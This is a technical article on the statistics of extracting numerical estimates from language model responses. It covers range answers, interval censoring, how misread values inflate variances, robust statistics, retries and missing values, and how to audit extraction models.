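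Bounds can be too wide to answer the research question. A common way to get a more precise result is to treat every value in the range as equally likely. The reply then has an average value of $(a+b)/2$, as with the arithmetic midpoint, and also a variance of its own:

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b\left(x-\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2dx=\frac{(b-a)^2}{12}$$

This adds 8.3 to the variance of the reply 10-20 and 75 to that of 10-40, an average of 16.7 over the five replies. The expected sample variance rises from 25.7 with midpoints alone to 42.4, and its square root rises from 5.1 to 6.5 days.

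That figure depends heavily on what the range means. These are the variances for 10-40 under different readings:

| Reading of 10-40 | Variance of the reply | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval, normal distribution | 59 | 7.7 |
| All values equally likely | 75 | 8.7 |
| 68% confidence interval, normal distribution | about 225 | about 15 |
| Two equally likely scenarios, 10 or 40 | 225 | 15 |

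Assuming that all values in the range are equally likely is unreasonable if the response also gives a best guess, or if the range describes separate scenarios. The assumption also works poorly for very wide ranges. For 1 million to 100 million spots, it implies a 91% chance that the answer is above 10 million, which few people who gave that range would accept. Ferson and Kreinovich's team point out that a method that assumes equal likelihood can only approximate the true distribution, even with an unlimited number of ranges.

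The calculation also gives single-number replies no variance of their own, although the model may have been just as unsure when it answered 14 as when it gave a range. A model that phrased more of its answers as ranges would seem more uncertain for that reason alone.

### Interval-censored data

Statisticians call a value *interval-censored* when they know only that it lies between two limits. For example, if a patient tests negative in March and positive in September, the infection began at some time in between. The standard treatment doesn't replace the interval with a number. It chooses a family of distributions, such as the normal, and looks for the member that makes the data most probable. Single numbers $x_i$ and ranges from $a_j$ to $b_j$ enter the same formula:

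$$L=\prod_i f(x_i)\prod_j\left[F(b_j)-F(a_j)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the probability density, and $F(b_j)-F(a_j)$ is the probability that a value falls inside the range. A narrow range affects the result almost as much as a single number, while a very wide one has little effect.

With this method, the ranges in the kitchen replies add almost no information. Fitting a normal distribution gives a mean of 13.7 and a standard deviation of 1.2, almost exactly what the same method gives for 12, 15 and 14 alone, because those three numbers fall well inside both ranges. (The method divides by the number of values; dividing by one less would give 1.5.) If the model gave 10-40 to allow for a much longer renovation, the fitted distribution does not reflect that.

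Standard methods for interval-censored data rely on the assumption that the limits give no information about the value except that it lies between them. *A Bayesian accelerated failure time model for interval censored three-state screening outcomes* (2021) explains that this holds when, for example, researchers fix the dates of medical tests in advance. When the assumption fails, standard methods usually give biased estimates. It may not hold for a model that chooses its own range, much as a survey respondent does.

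Angelov, Ekström and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile regression with interval-censored data in questionnaire-based studies*, simulated this problem for respondents who choose their own ranges. They created three groups of artificial respondents, with the median rising by 12 from each group to the next. In one group, the true value was usually nearer the upper end of the range, and in another it was equally often near either end. With 1,500 respondents, a standard method estimated the increase between groups as 14.1, about 17% too large, and increasing the sample to that size had barely reduced the error. Two answering models could differ in the same way if one tends to put its best guess near the bottom of its ranges and the other in the middle.

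One remedy is to split each range, ask the respondent which part contains the value, and use the replies to estimate where values tend to lie. In a simulation, this reduced the error in this step to 0.4%, even though a quarter of the respondents didn't answer the follow-up question. A researcher could similarly ask a language model whether 10-25 or 25-40 days is more likely, which requires a less precise answer than a single number.

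The comparison with surveys is limited because a person who says that rice costs 30 to 50 pesos is describing a price that exists, while a model that writes 10-40 may have no exact estimate behind the range. For a language model, the hidden value is perhaps best understood as the number it would have given if the prompt had required one, and a researcher can test this by prompting for a single number.

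### Asking for one number or a distribution

Most of these difficulties disappear if the prompt asks for a single number. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, did this with 15 open models on Fermi questions, which require a rough estimate of a quantity that nobody can look up. Their parser extracted a value from at least 98.5% of each model's answers.

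With one alternative prompt, the model works out a range but reports a single number. It is told to give a value that the answer is certainly above and one that it is certainly below, tighten whichever bound has the weaker argument, and report the geometric midpoint. The response must include both bounds as well as the final number, so the dataset can also record the width of the range. Because the model applies the midpoint rule itself, the researcher doesn't have to guess which midpoint it would have chosen.

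There is little evidence about whether bracketing improves the estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the bracketing prompt as one of five templates distributed among a team of five models. Together, the templates reduced the team's error by about 0.10 orders of magnitude, or 4.6%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six prompt changes. Fortuna and Bertalanič give no separate result for bracketing. The required format may also have weakened any effect, because it puts the final number before the bracket and the models had no separate reasoning stage.

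Requiring a single number hides the model's uncertainty, and repeating the question doesn't necessarily reveal it. On at least half of the questions, three or more of Qwen3-14B's five answers were identical, yet its typical error was 1.56 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 36. The spread of its answers was therefore a misleading measure of its uncertainty. The models tested were fairly small and sampled at a low temperature, which makes answers less varied, so the mismatch between consistency and accuracy may be smaller elsewhere. Still, an occasional range, such as "somewhere between 1 million and 100 million", would have been more informative than five identical answers.

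Jhang asked for five candidate estimates with a weight for each, a format between a single number and a full distribution. Candidates can represent two separate scenarios, which a range can't. However, asking for several estimates did not consistently reduce the biases Jhang was studying.

OpenEstimate asks for the whole distribution. Renda and colleagues gave six models descriptions of 178 statistics from data on jobs, company finance and health, and had them choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and set its parameters. Researchers can then check separately whether the centre is close to the truth and whether the stated uncertainty is about right. If the uncertainty is right, the truth should fall in the lowest quarter of the distribution 25% of the time. It fell there more often for all the model families, so the models tended to overestimate and did not state enough uncertainty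 to allow for it. Single numbers would have shown the overestimates but not whether the stated uncertainty allowed for them.

A distribution takes more work to extract than a single number, and its parameters can introduce a new kind of unit error. A lognormal distribution's parameters describe the logarithm of the quantity, so a median of $30 requires a parameter of about 3.4. Renda and colleagues warn in their prompt that entering 30 would imply a median of $10 trillion. A parser would copy the 30 without catching the error. They also tried asking for five percentiles in the original units, or for a mean and standard deviation, and the format made no important difference to performance on the two models they tested. Percentiles seem safer because a person checking the extracted data can easily see whether $30 is a sensible median.

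## What extraction errors do to means, variances and distributions

If an evaluation only marks answers right or wrong, misreading 1% of them can change the score by at most one percentage point. There is no such limit on the change in an average of estimates, because a single misread number can be a thousand times too large. Researchers often find that their extraction model reads about 99% of responses correctly and ignore the other 1%, which is fairly safe for right-or-wrong scores but not for averages.

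### How errors add to the variance

Suppose the stated answers have mean $u$ and variance $s^2$. The extraction step reads most of them correctly, but for a share $e$ it records values from a different distribution, with mean $m$ and variance $t^2$. Suppose also that it is equally likely to misread any answer, large or small. The correctly read answers then still have mean $u$ and variance $s^2$, and the mean of all the recorded values is

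$$(1-e)u + em = u + e(m-u)$$

The variance of the recorded values has two parts. One is the average variance within the two groups, $(1-e)s^2 + et^2$. The other comes from the gap between the groups' means. The overall mean is $e(m-u)$ away from $u$ and $(1-e)(m-u)$ away from $m$, so the average squared distance is

$$(1-e)\,e^2(m-u)^2 + e\,(1-e)^2(m-u)^2 = e(1-e)(m-u)^2$$

Adding the two parts gives

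$$\text{recorded variance} = (1-e)s^2 + et^2 + e(1-e)(m-u)^2$$

Halving a small error rate roughly halves the variance that extraction errors add, but making each error ten times larger multiplies that added variance by about a hundred. At a 1% error rate, the misread values have to be about ten standard deviations from the true mean to double the variance. Dropping the word "million" from an answer can therefore change the variance a lot, whereas copying 41 million as 42 million hardly changes it.

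### One misread answer in a hundred

Suppose 100 estimates of the number of giraffe spots have a mean of 40 million and a standard deviation of 5 million. The table shows what happens if the extraction step misreads one of them. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimates' base-10 logarithms, where a difference of 1 means a factor of ten.

| The misread value | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, log scale |
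|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 million | 5 million | 0.05 |
| 40 | 39.6 million | 6.4 million | 0.60 |
| 4 million | 39.6 million | 6.1 million | 0.11 |
| 400 million | 43.6 million | 36 million | 0.11 |
| 40 billion | 440 million | 4 billion | 0.30 |

If the extraction model copies "40 million" as 40, the ordinary mean and standard deviation change too little for anyone to notice. A count can't be negative, so the extracted value can be at most 40 million too low, but it can be too high by any amount. Writing "billion" for "million" multiplies the mean by 11 and the standard deviation by about 800.

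Taking logarithms reverses this pattern. Because 40 is a million times too small, it is six units away on the log scale, while 40 billion is only three units away. A standard deviation of 0.05 means a typical estimate is within about 13% of the centre, and 0.60 means it is within a factor of four. A researcher who saw only the 0.60 would think the model's estimates were very imprecise.

Many estimation studies use logarithms. Jhang's index of anchoring, for example, has the logarithm of 2.25 as its denominator. If a study averaged this index over 100 pairs of estimates and the extraction step dropped the word "million" from one estimate, the average would move by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

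If 1% of extractions are wrong and the errors are independent, 37% of sets of 100 estimates contain no errors and 26% contain two or more. In a study that compares two conditions with 100 estimates each, there is a 46% chance that one condition contains at least one error and the other contains none. One condition could then have a standard deviation of 5 million and the other 4 billion, even though the extraction model was equally reliable in both. Equal error rates prevent extraction errors from distorting a comparison of means or variances only when the errors are small or the samples are large enough for both conditions to contain many of them.

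### Medians and shares

The median of 100 sorted estimates is halfway between the 50th and 51st values. If the extraction step misreads an estimate above the median as 40, that value moves to the bottom of the list and the values that were below it move up one place. The median is now halfway between the old 49th and 50th values. With a standard deviation of 5 million, neighbouring values near the middle are about 125,000 apart, so the median falls by roughly 0.3%. If the misread estimate was below the median, the median doesn't change. The size of the error doesn't matter, because 40 and 4 million would both go to the bottom of the list.

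The same reasoning applies to other statistics based on rank. The interquartile range, the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, rises from about 6.7 million to about 6.8 million if one estimate is read as 40. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the top and bottom 5% of values before averaging, falls to about 39.9 million.

Robust statistics like these have drawbacks. When there are no errors and the estimates follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the median is about 25% larger than that of the mean, so a researcher needs more answers for the same precision. The median can also jump if the answers form two clusters. For example, if 51 estimates are 60 million and 49 are 20 million, the median is 60 million. If the extraction step misreads two of the higher estimates as 60 instead of 60 million, the median drops to 20 million.

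A share above a threshold is even easier to protect. Each misread answer can cross the threshold at most once, so an error rate of $e$ can change the share by at most $e$, however large the errors are and whichever answers they affect. The threshold can be anywhere, so the same limit applies to the whole cumulative distribution, which gives the share of values at or below each possible number:

$$|F_{\text{recorded}}(x) - F_{\text{stated}}(x)| \le e \quad \text{for every } x$$

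Dropping answers has a similar effect. If a share $d$ of the answers is missing, the share of the remaining answers above a threshold can differ from the true share by at most $d$. The difference between two conditions can change by up to twice as much if errors raise the share in one and lower it in the other.

The donation-bet study by Betley and colleagues benefits from this because its bias score is based on such a share. With a fixed threshold, misreading 1% of the answers could change the share by at most 0.01 and the score by at most 0.02, far less than the gap of about 0.64 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. The threshold is itself a median, so a few misreadings should barely move it. If the study had compared mean estimates instead, a single answer extracted with a misplaced "billion" could have determined the result.

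### When the extreme values are real

Language models sometimes give absurd answers, so a standard deviation of 4 billion may not come from the extraction step, even though a researcher will probably suspect it. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models for rough estimates. One set of 15 questions, MARBLES, asked how many marbles, M&Ms or US quarters would fill containers such as a shot glass. Another set, FUTURE, gave a figure for one period, usually from the previous year, and asked for the next period's figure.

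The team collected 30 responses to each question and had GPT-4o-mini extract the estimates. If GPT-4o-mini couldn't extract a number, they asked the answering model again, up to three times. They then checked the extraction by hand and reported 100% accuracy, but did not say how many responses they checked. For each question, they compared the median and the mean of the 30 estimates with the true value. An error of 1 means the median or mean was off by 100% of the true value.

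| Source of estimates | MARBLES, median | MARBLES, mean | FUTURE, median | FUTURE, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 0.49 | 4,555.78 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 1,587.59 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| People | 0.57 | 0.91 | – | – |

Llama-2-70B's median answer was about as accurate as the median from a group of people, but its mean was useless. The model gave 450 answers to the MARBLES questions, and a single answer two million times too large would be enough to make the mean that inaccurate.

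When asked for the number of marbles in a measuring cup, Mixtral-8x7B gave 30 different answers between 0 and 73,384. The true number was 62 and the median answer was 81. The model answered 73,384 after calculating the cup's volume as 3,844 cubic inches, more than 200 times too large, and 0 after reasoning that standard marbles could not fill the cup at all. A careful human reader would record both numbers, because the model presented each as its final answer.

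Using the median instead of the mean made much less difference on FUTURE, probably because the question already contained a number close to the answer. For Mixtral-8x7B, both had an error of 0.09 there. On a third set of questions, about Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state, the mean was sometimes slightly better. These models are all old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors of this size.

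An extreme value in the dataset may be the model's actual answer or GPT-4o-mini's misreading of it, and the only way to tell is to check the original response. The median reduces the influence of both. That suits Chuang and colleagues, who wanted the best single estimate a model could give, but a study of how often a model gives dangerously wrong answers would lose its main result if it reported only the median. Such a study should also report the share of extreme answers.

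The zeros are harder to interpret. When asked for Tesla's revenue in early 2024, Mistral-7B answered 0 in 9 of its 30 responses. In one, it explained that the question was too speculative and its final answer was "therefore" 0. The extraction was correct, but the model was declining to estimate. Treating these nine zeros as revenue predictions gives a lower mean and a larger spread than the model's real predictions have. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so an analysis on a log scale has to drop these answers or replace them with an arbitrary small number.

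### Retries and missing values

Dropping unreadable responses biases the results if their estimates tend to differ from those in readable responses. Retries cause the same bias, as they do for range answers.

For example, suppose a model answers "40 million" in 70% of its responses, and the extraction step always finds this number. The other 30% give an answer of roughly 400 million, but with so much hedging that the extraction step finds a number in only half of them.

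| | All stated answers | Values the extraction step can read |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers at 400 million | 30% | 17.6% |
| Mean | 148 million | 104 million |
| Standard deviation | 165 million | 137 million |
| Median | 40 million | 40 million |

The second column is the same whether the researcher drops the unreadable responses or replaces them by retrying. Dropping them leaves about 85 values out of 100, so the reader can see that some are missing. With up to three retries, only about one run in 2,000 ends without a value and the dataset looks complete, so the researcher should report how often extraction failed on the first attempt.

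Retries do have an advantage when a study combines several questions. If extraction fails on half of the responses to one question and on none of the responses to another, dropping the failures gives the first question half as much weight as the second. Retries keep the number of values per question equal, although the first question's values may still come from an unrepresentative half of its responses.

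Skipping can also remove whole questions. Abaskohi and colleagues, who retry and then skip, report that the small model Llama-3.2-1B had the best score on their 30 real-world scenarios, 59.09%, but needed far more retries on them than any other model. That score matches 13 correct out of 22 but no whole number out of 30, so eight scenarios probably yielded no usable set of answers. Counting those eight as failures would lower the score to 43%. The model would still come first, but its lead over DeepSeek V3.2 would shrink from 22 points to 7.

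### Filling a blank with zero

Some studies record a missing answer as 0. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models use the numbers they know when they compare two things, such as the lengths of two rivers. They asked for each number with three different wordings and used a parsing rule to extract the answers. They measured how much the three answers differed with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the rule found no number, they entered 0 to penalise the model for not giving one.

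Suppose a model gives the capacity of a stadium as 500 twice, and the rule finds nothing in its third response.

| Recorded values | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500 (blank left out) | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 500, 500, 0 | 333 | 236 | 0.71 |
| 500, 0, 0 | 167 | 236 | 1.41 |
| 500, 1,000, 1,500 | 1,000 | 408 | 0.41 |

The last row is Lehmann and colleagues' example of widely spread answers. By this measure, a model that gave the same answer twice and had one unreadable response is less consistent than a model whose highest answer is three times its lowest. The result of 0.71 comes only from one of the three answers being missing, and it would be the same whatever number the model had given twice.

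The study used the coefficient as a rough indicator of how confident a model was in its number, but a format that the rule can't read is weak evidence about confidence. A penalty for missing answers may be reasonable if the score is meant to cover every kind of failure. The penalty probably had little effect for most of the ten models, because the average rate of missing numbers was below 1% for seven of them. The rate averaged 11.4% for Llama3-8B and reached 47.6% on one of the ten datasets. If 11.4% of its answers failed independently, about 30% of the items would contain at least one zero.

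It would have been clearer to calculate the spread from the answers the rule could extract and to report the number of blanks separately. An item with only one extracted answer would then correctly have no measured spread.

### Errors that make answers look more consistent

Extraction errors can also make the spread too small. In the formula for the recorded variance, this happens when

$$t^2 + (1-e)(m-u)^2 < s^2$$

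The misread values must therefore vary less than the real answers and lie close to their mean. An extraction model that supplies its own estimate when a response is unclear could easily produce such values. If it writes 40 million, a typical answer, for 10% of the giraffe responses, the standard deviation falls from 5 million to 4.7 million and the mean doesn't change.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely for all answers. When they are not, it is easier to write each recorded value as the stated answer $S$ plus an error $D$:

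$$\text{Var}(S+D) = \text{Var}(S) + \text{Var}(D) + 2\,\text{Cov}(S,D)$$

The last term, the covariance, is negative if the extraction step tends to lower high answers and raise low ones. If it is negative enough, the recorded variance is too small.

The parsing rule in the study by Lehmann and colleagues probably had this effect. If a response contained several numbers, the rule recorded the one closest to the true value. The team chose this rule because models often mentioned a year, as in "In 2023, the city had a population of…". It handles years well, but it also corrects some of the model's mistakes. Suppose the true capacity of a stadium is 460, and all three responses mention both 450 and 700. The model's final answers are 700, 450 and 700, but the rule records 450 each time. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.19 to 0, and the model appears both accurate and consistent. The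 same study's treatment of blanks has the opposite effect on the spread, exaggerating it.

Dropping unusual answers reduces the measured spread disproportionately. The extraction model might abstain whenever a giraffe estimate is more than 10 million from the mean, perhaps because such numbers seem implausible. It would then drop fewer than 5% of the answers but lower the standard deviation by 12%, to 4.4 million. For a model like Llama-2-70B, dropping a few extreme answers would remove almost all of the variance.

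Rounding can increase or decrease the spread. Suppose one model's estimates have a mean of 40 million and a standard deviation of 5 million, and the extraction model rounds each to the nearest 10 million. The recorded standard deviation rises to 5.7 million, because an answer of 46 million becomes 50 million. If another model's estimates have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2 million, nearly all of them become 40 million and the recorded standard deviation falls to 1.1 million. Rounding therefore raises the ratio of the two standard deviations from 2.5 to about 5.

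### Splitting error into bias and variance

Some studies don't just report a model's error but also divide it into a part that repeats and a part that varies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to ask whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They asked the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two terms:

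$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. The models became more incoherent as they reasoned longer, which the researchers take as a sign that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

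Extraction errors could badly distort this measure in a study of numerical estimates. Suppose the true number of giraffe spots were 50 million. A model whose estimates have a mean of 40 million and a standard deviation of 5 million has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 25 (in millions squared), so its error-incoherence is 25/125, or 20%. Most of its error is a consistent underestimate. If the extraction step reads one estimate in 100 as 40, the figure rises to 27%. If it instead reads that estimate as 40 billion, the figure rises to 99%, and the model's errors appear almost purely random.

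Rare, large extraction errors nearly always add much more to the variance than to the squared bias. If the model itself is unbiased, misreading a share $e$ of its answers adds $e(1-e)(m-u)^2$ to the variance and only $e^2(m-u)^2$ to the squared bias. At an error rate of 1%, 99% of the added squared error is variance.

*The Hot Mess of AI* avoided this danger because its main experiments used multiple-choice questions, software tasks marked by unit tests, and a simulated optimisation problem, rather than open-ended numerical estimates. For the multiple-choice knowledge tests, the team wrote its own extraction functions and often asked the model to put a probability for each option between special markers. The paper does not describe using a second model to extract these answers.

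Parsing failures could still affect the results slightly. When Hägele and colleagues couldn't parse an answer, they recorded equal probabilities for all the options. Suppose a model picks the right option out of four in 29 responses, and the parser can't read the 30th. All of the measured error on that question then comes from the unreadable response, and by the Brier score, which sums the squared errors over the options, 97% of it counts as variance. If the model picks the same wrong option 29 times, the unreadable response raises its error-incoherence from 0 to only 1.2%, or to 0.2% with the logarithmic measure that the study mainly used. The team mentions that this fallback affects the two measures differently, and that in their comparison of open model families they needed it only for Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

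Formatting errors are unlikely to explain the main finding that models become more incoherent with longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 showed this pattern even though it gave its probabilities in the wrong format in at most 0.04% of responses. The highest rate among the leading models was 1.82%, for o4-mini with a medium reasoning budget. Its rate with a low budget was 0.90%, so a study of smaller differences between budgets would need to check whether formatting contributed.

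### Noise that averaging does not remove

Averaging many responses removes some extraction errors and leaves others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a model's scores in a way that makes the distinction clear:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Prediction variance arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different selection of questions would give a different score. Averaging several responses to each question reduces prediction variance but not data variance. Wang lists answer extraction and prompt formatting among the sources of prediction noise.

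Whether this is right for an extraction error depends on whether the error varies between responses to the same question. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions in a test correctly every time, but the extraction step fails in 10% of cases, and each failure counts as a wrong answer.

| When extraction fails | Measured accuracy | Prediction variance | Data variance | Standard error with 1 response per question | With 30 responses |
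|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| Always on the same 10 questions | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 3 points | 3 points |

In the second row, the extraction step might fail because the answers to those ten questions need a thousands separator. Repeated sampling can't distinguish this from a test with ten hard questions. In both rows, the measured accuracy stays 10 points too low however many responses the researcher collects. Neither variance term includes this error because it is a bias.

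Better statistical methods can make extraction errors more likely to affect a study's conclusions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 11 points for a standard comparison to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. If extraction fails on 3% more of one model's answers than of the other's, the standard comparison would probably not detect the difference. The more sensitive comparison might detect it, and the researcher would conclude that one model was better.

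All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and Wang notes that the results may not apply to other kinds of evaluation. When every value is 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy, so it can't exceed 0.25 and a few misread answers can't change it much. The variance of numerical estimates has no such limit, so a few misread answers can change it a lot. Extraction errors that hardly affect the error bars on a mathematics benchmark may therefore have a much larger effect on those for estimates of giraffe spots.

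More questions don't necessarily help either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied language models that judge or label text. The usual standard error shrinks as the number of items grows, but the effect of choosing a particular judge and prompt does not. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that took such choices into account. In the safety test, differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%.

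An extraction model is also a single fixed choice, so the same argument should apply to it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and the extraction step always lowers it by one point. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points, and a 95% confidence interval contains the true accuracy in 94.5% of studies, close to the intended 95%. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.5 points, and the interval contains the true accuracy in only about 48% of studies, because the additional data narrow the interval without removing the one-point error.

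Messing's percentages are probably too high for extraction. Judges have to decide whether a borderline response is safe, whereas people usually agree on which number a response gives. Molfese and colleagues found similar agreement for multiple-choice letters. The effect should be largest for responses with ranges, revisions or several candidate answers.

### Tests that compare whole distributions

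The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Abaskohi and colleagues use to compare a model's random draws with true ones, is fairly resistant to rare extraction errors. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Misreading a share $e$ of the answers moves the recorded cumulative distribution by at most $e$ at any point, so it changes the largest gap by at most $e$.

Abaskohi and colleagues reject a model's 100 draws only if the test gives a p-value below 0.0001, which requires a gap of about 0.22. One misread draw can change the gap by at most 0.01, however large the error, so it affects the verdict only for a model already very close to the limit.

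The tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. In an additional experiment, the team collected 1,000 draws for some models, and at that size a gap of about 0.07 leads to rejection. If extraction misread 8% of the draws as smaller than they were, a model that sampled perfectly could fail for that reason alone, though it would usually pass with 100 draws.

The limit does not help when extraction changes nearly every value. Suppose a model draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1, and the extraction prompt asks for whole numbers. Half the draws become 0 and the other half 1. This produces a gap of 0.5, so the model fails even with 100 draws. Rounding to two decimal places would produce a gap of only about 0.005.

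Abaskohi and colleagues also report a score based on the Wasserstein distance, which is more sensitive to the size of an error. To calculate this distance for two samples of equal size, a researcher sorts both, pairs their values in order, and averages the absolute differences. With 100 giraffe estimates, misreading one as 40 changes the distance by at most about 0.4 million, while misreading one as 40 billion adds roughly 400 million. The Wasserstein distance helps reveal that a model's extreme values are too far from the centre, but a researcher who relies on it has to check the largest and smallest recorded values against the original responses.

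## Checking the extraction model and correcting for its errors

Researchers who favor auditing want studies to report how accurate their extraction models are, just as chemists usually report how accurate an instrument was on samples of known concentration. Each study needs its own check, since accuracy in one study may not carry over to another. The check is fairly easy, because most people can find the final number in a response in well under a minute. Researchers can then use these human readings to correct the results they publish.

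### Designing a human audit

The auditor should randomly sample responses from each answering model in each condition, because an overall error rate can hide a high rate in one group. *Dementia-R1* (2026), which trains a model to predict the course of dementia, used Qwen2.5-14B to extract three kinds of clinical score from doctors' notes. Experts checked 200 notes for each kind and found 11 errors in 600, or 1.83%. Most of the errors were in scores for the MMSE, a memory and thinking test with the finest scale of the three, so its error rate was at least 3%, compared with at most 1.25% for the other two combined.

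The person reading a response should see the question but not the value the extraction model recorded, because it is easy to agree with a plausible number already on the screen. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the first author saw both the extracted answer and the correct one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports one error in 200 extractions, but its reviewers also saw both. Reviewers who couldn't see the extracted answer might have found more. Hiding the name of the answering model also helps, as does having two people read some of the same responses, since an extraction model can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

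The reader writes down a number with its unit, both ends of a range, or "no single answer". Code then compares this with the recorded value. For the bench question, the possible results include:

| Human reading | Recorded value | Count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1,800 | Correct |
| 1,800 | 30 | Extraction error |
| 1,800 | UNKNOWN | Extraction failure |
| No single answer | UNKNOWN | Correct abstention |
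| No single answer | 900 | Invented value |

These counts should stay separate because only some of the mistakes leave a missing value. The one error reported in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* was an extraction failure. The response said "Singapore Island, 55", and the extraction model returned an empty string.

Correct abstentions can also change how a result should be interpreted. In *LogicSkills*, training a small Llama model on two other logic tasks lowered its accuracy at judging arguments from 36.7% to 21.3%, mainly because it chose an answer less often. The share of responses that chose an answer fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses hardly changed. Many of the other responses repeated the options or reasoned in circles.

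### What a clean audit can miss

The 98–99% accuracy reported for *LogicSkills* comes from a random sample of 100 cases. GPT-4o, which had extracted the answers, also compared each one with the original response and flagged five as possibly unfaithful. A person reviewed those five and a random ten of the other 95. One flagged case was a clear error, and another was a badly formed formula that the extraction model had copied without repairing.

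If GPT-4o makes the same mistake when it extracts an answer and when it checks it, this design can't detect the mistake unless it is among the ten unflagged cases that a person read. Nobody read the other 85 unflagged cases, and the accuracy figure counts them all as correct. If 23 of the 95 unflagged answers had been wrong, a random sample of ten would still have contained no errors about 5% of the time. The real error rate is probably far lower than 23 in 95, but the evidence for this comes mostly from GPT-4o's checks of its own extractions.

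Even if a person reads all 100 responses and finds no errors, the true error rate could be about 3%, since $0.97^{100}$ is roughly 5%. The chance of missing a type of error altogether depends on how common it is:

| Share of responses with the error | Chance that 100 readings miss it | Chance that 300 readings miss it | Readings for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | 59 |
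| 1% | 37% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |

Comparing error rates between two conditions requires reading even more responses. An auditor would need to read about 770 responses in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 3%.

These limits matter most for rare, very large errors. Suppose the extraction model records "billion" instead of "million" for one giraffe estimate in 1,000. The recorded mean doubles from 40 million to about 80 million, and an audit of 100 random responses has a 90% chance of missing the error. The researcher can find such errors more reliably by sorting the recorded values and reading every response whose value is, say, more than ten times the median for its question or less than a tenth of it. The cut-off should be the same in every condition. A random sample of the remaining responses is still necessary,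 because sorting won't reveal misreadings close to the median.

Testing an extraction model on text with known answers allows much larger samples than an audit does. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) had GPT-5.4 read prose versions of structured records about invented people. In 93.08% of 43,200 comparisons, its readings matched those that code took directly from the records. Replacing the model's readings with the code's changed the final results by only about two percentage points. An estimation study could similarly write several thousand responses around known numbers, with revisions, ranges and changes of unit. Invented responses may be easier to read than real ones, so this test can't replace an audit, but it can reveal errors that an audit would probably miss.

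### Reading the same response again

Repeating an extraction reveals only the errors that vary between runs. Wu and colleagues sent DeepSeek identical requests twice at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. DeepSeek returned the same values both times for all 76 fields on all four versions of the records they repeated, including wrong values for two fields.

A second extraction model can catch some of these repeated mistakes. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), one model extracted fields from a document and got 73.3% of the values right. Another call, which saw the document and the first set of answers, raised this to 80.5%, a useful gain that still left about a fifth of the values wrong. The choice of checker also matters. In the study by Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek had caught most of Qwen-plus's errors, but Qwen-plus caught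 neither of DeepSeek's two errors and objected to 13 correct fields.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two extraction models each misread 1% of responses. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same response about once in 10,000 responses. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, this would happen about 31 times in 10,000, and comparing the models' outputs could miss up to 31% of each model's errors.

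Using models from different developers doesn't solve this problem. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and also read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for pairs from the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, so replacing both extraction models with better ones may leave a larger share of the remaining errors undetected.

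Agreement between two models is stronger evidence of a correct extraction for numbers than for true-or-false verdicts, because two models that misread an estimate independently will rarely give the same wrong number. But they will agree if both make the same natural mistake, such as taking the top of a range or missing a change of unit.

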